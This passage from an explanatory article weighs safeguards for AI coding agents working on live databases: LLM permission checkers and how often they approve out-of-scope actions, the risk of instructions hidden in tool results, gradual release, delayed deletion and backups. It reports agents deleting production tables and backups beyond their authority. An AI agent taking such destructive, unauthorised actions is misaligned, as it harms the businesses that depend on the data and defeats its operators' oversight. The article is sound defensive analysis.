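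Outside researchers got much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products on tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. They then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the products judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Approved, with scope stated | Blocked, with scope stated |
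|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

The first two columns make the checkers look worse than they are, because the requests were deliberately vague. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output, such as a rule against deleting other people's files. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, so its 89% measures an easier task. Stating the scope helped the agents as well as the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran the operations tasks from the beginning with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. But the sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's answers, and a real user might leave out the rule that mattered.

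The shop's developer did state the scope, but that wouldn't help. Claude Code's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not tool results. It would read a request to clear the test database and a command that uses TEST_DATABASE_URL, so it probably wouldn't block the command.

The closest case in the study by Yang and colleagues is a command that cancels a job by its number. When checkers were told the scope but couldn't see tool results, they approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. When they could also see the results, which showed whose job it was, they approved 4%.

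Anthropic doesn't show the checker tool results because an attacker could hide instructions in them. In its tests, the checker also performed worse when it was given both the tool results and the agent's own messages. A reasonable compromise would be to give the checker a few facts that software has looked up itself, such as the server's name and whether it is live.

### Gradual release and rollback

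Companies often apply a change to a small share of their systems first and reverse it if something goes wrong. This can reveal an error and limit its damage, but can't prevent it on the systems that change first. It can't protect the shop, because one command empties the whole table on its only live database. Deleting the orders in small batches, and pausing after the first to check that the live site still shows every order, would give similar protection.

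Gradual release is more useful when an agent changes a setting on many machines. If the agent is sending a wrong database address to 1,000 servers and starts with 10, someone can stop the change when only 1% are affected. New program versions and configuration changes triggered about two-thirds of the Google outages described earlier, so there are many faults this method could catch. That figure doesn't show how many other faults gradual release had already stopped before they caused an outage.

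Writes to the wrong database can succeed without any error, so monitoring has to count both failed requests and the orders that arrive in the right database.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement crosses a set threshold. It limits the damage only if the previous version is safe, which it wasn't at Knight Capital. Rolling back a setting also doesn't bring back database rows that a program has already deleted.

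### Delayed deletion and backups

Delayed deletion limits damage by keeping the data recoverable for a while. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions made on its website, and after the PocketOS incident it extended the delay to deletions requested by programs. A customer would now have two days to undo a request like the one PocketOS's agent sent.

The shop's data would still disappear immediately, because Railway delays the deletion of whole storage volumes, but not of rows or tables inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad reported that a command had destroyed the tables of a live business database with no backups switched on, and asked for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The accepted answer was that Railway can't undo commands run inside a database.

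The shop could instead build a delay into the database. When a program sends a command to delete a table, the database would rename the table and delete it two days later. The live site would immediately lose access to its orders, which would reveal the mistake. Staff could then restore access by changing the name back.

Zhong and colleagues built a similar safeguard for files. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%), and users had to respond to fewer prompts. But YoloFS can hold back only changes to files, so it wouldn't delay a command sent to a database on another computer.

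Backups are the last safeguard, and they also only limit damage. Suppose the shop takes 20 orders an hour and its latest backup is 15 hours old. Restoring the backup would lose 300 orders instead of 200,000. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of reports with a known outcome involved harm that users could not fully reverse.

The agent must not be able to delete the backups along with the data, as an agent did at PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting backups too, and that it keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. A company that wants to control its own recovery should keep at least one copy in a different account, under a key that the agent has no access to.

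### Safeguards that fail together

| Safeguard | Main effect | What happens in the shop example | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live keys | Prevents | Fails, because the string includes the live password | An agent that finds the live key elsewhere |
| Password issued for the task | Prevents | Stops the login | An issuing service that reads the same wrong setting |
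| Prompt naming the live server | Reveals | Stops the command if the developer reads it | Habit, or an "always allow" rule |
| Gradual release | Reveals and limits | Does not apply to a single command | An error that monitoring can't see |
| Delayed deletion of volumes | Limits | Does not apply inside the database | A key that can cancel the delay |
| Separate backup | Limits | Restores all but the newest orders | A key that also opens the backup |

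Several safeguards are much less useful if one mistake can defeat them all. Suppose a prompt, a deletion delay and a backup each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 cases. But if the agent has a key that bypasses all three in 2% of cases, all three fail about 2.1% of the time, or 21 times as often. Removing that key would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth safeguard that the same key could bypass.

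A settings file can also be a single point of failure. In the shop, the agent, the prompt and the permission checker could all rely on the same wrong label. Querying the server for its identity adds a source of information that a mistake in the file can't affect.

### Speed and unattended agents

If an agent needs approval 500 times in a session and the developer takes five seconds each time, the developer spends about 42 minutes on approvals. An automatic checker with the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier tests would wrongly block about two of those actions, and the agent could usually find another way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also found that adopters in business accounts completed about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt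 it early may have been more productive anyway.

Safer permission systems don't always reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Sharma and colleagues found that two systems, Progent and AC4A, allowed similar weighted shares of unneeded actions (10% and 11%). Progent didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, while AC4A cut it from 86% to 51%. Auto mode cut completion by only about three percentage points but allowed 30% of the unneeded actions. The researchers had to test auto mode differently and on fewer actions, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

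The case for replacing routine approval prompts with an automatic checker is strong, since tired people catch so little. It is much weaker for permanent changes to live data, where even one missed dangerous command in ten is too many. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An agent can reasonably work unattended if its credentials can't reach live data, or if someone can undo its changes there. Few tasks require emptying a live table, so asking a person to type the server's name before each of these tasks would take little time.
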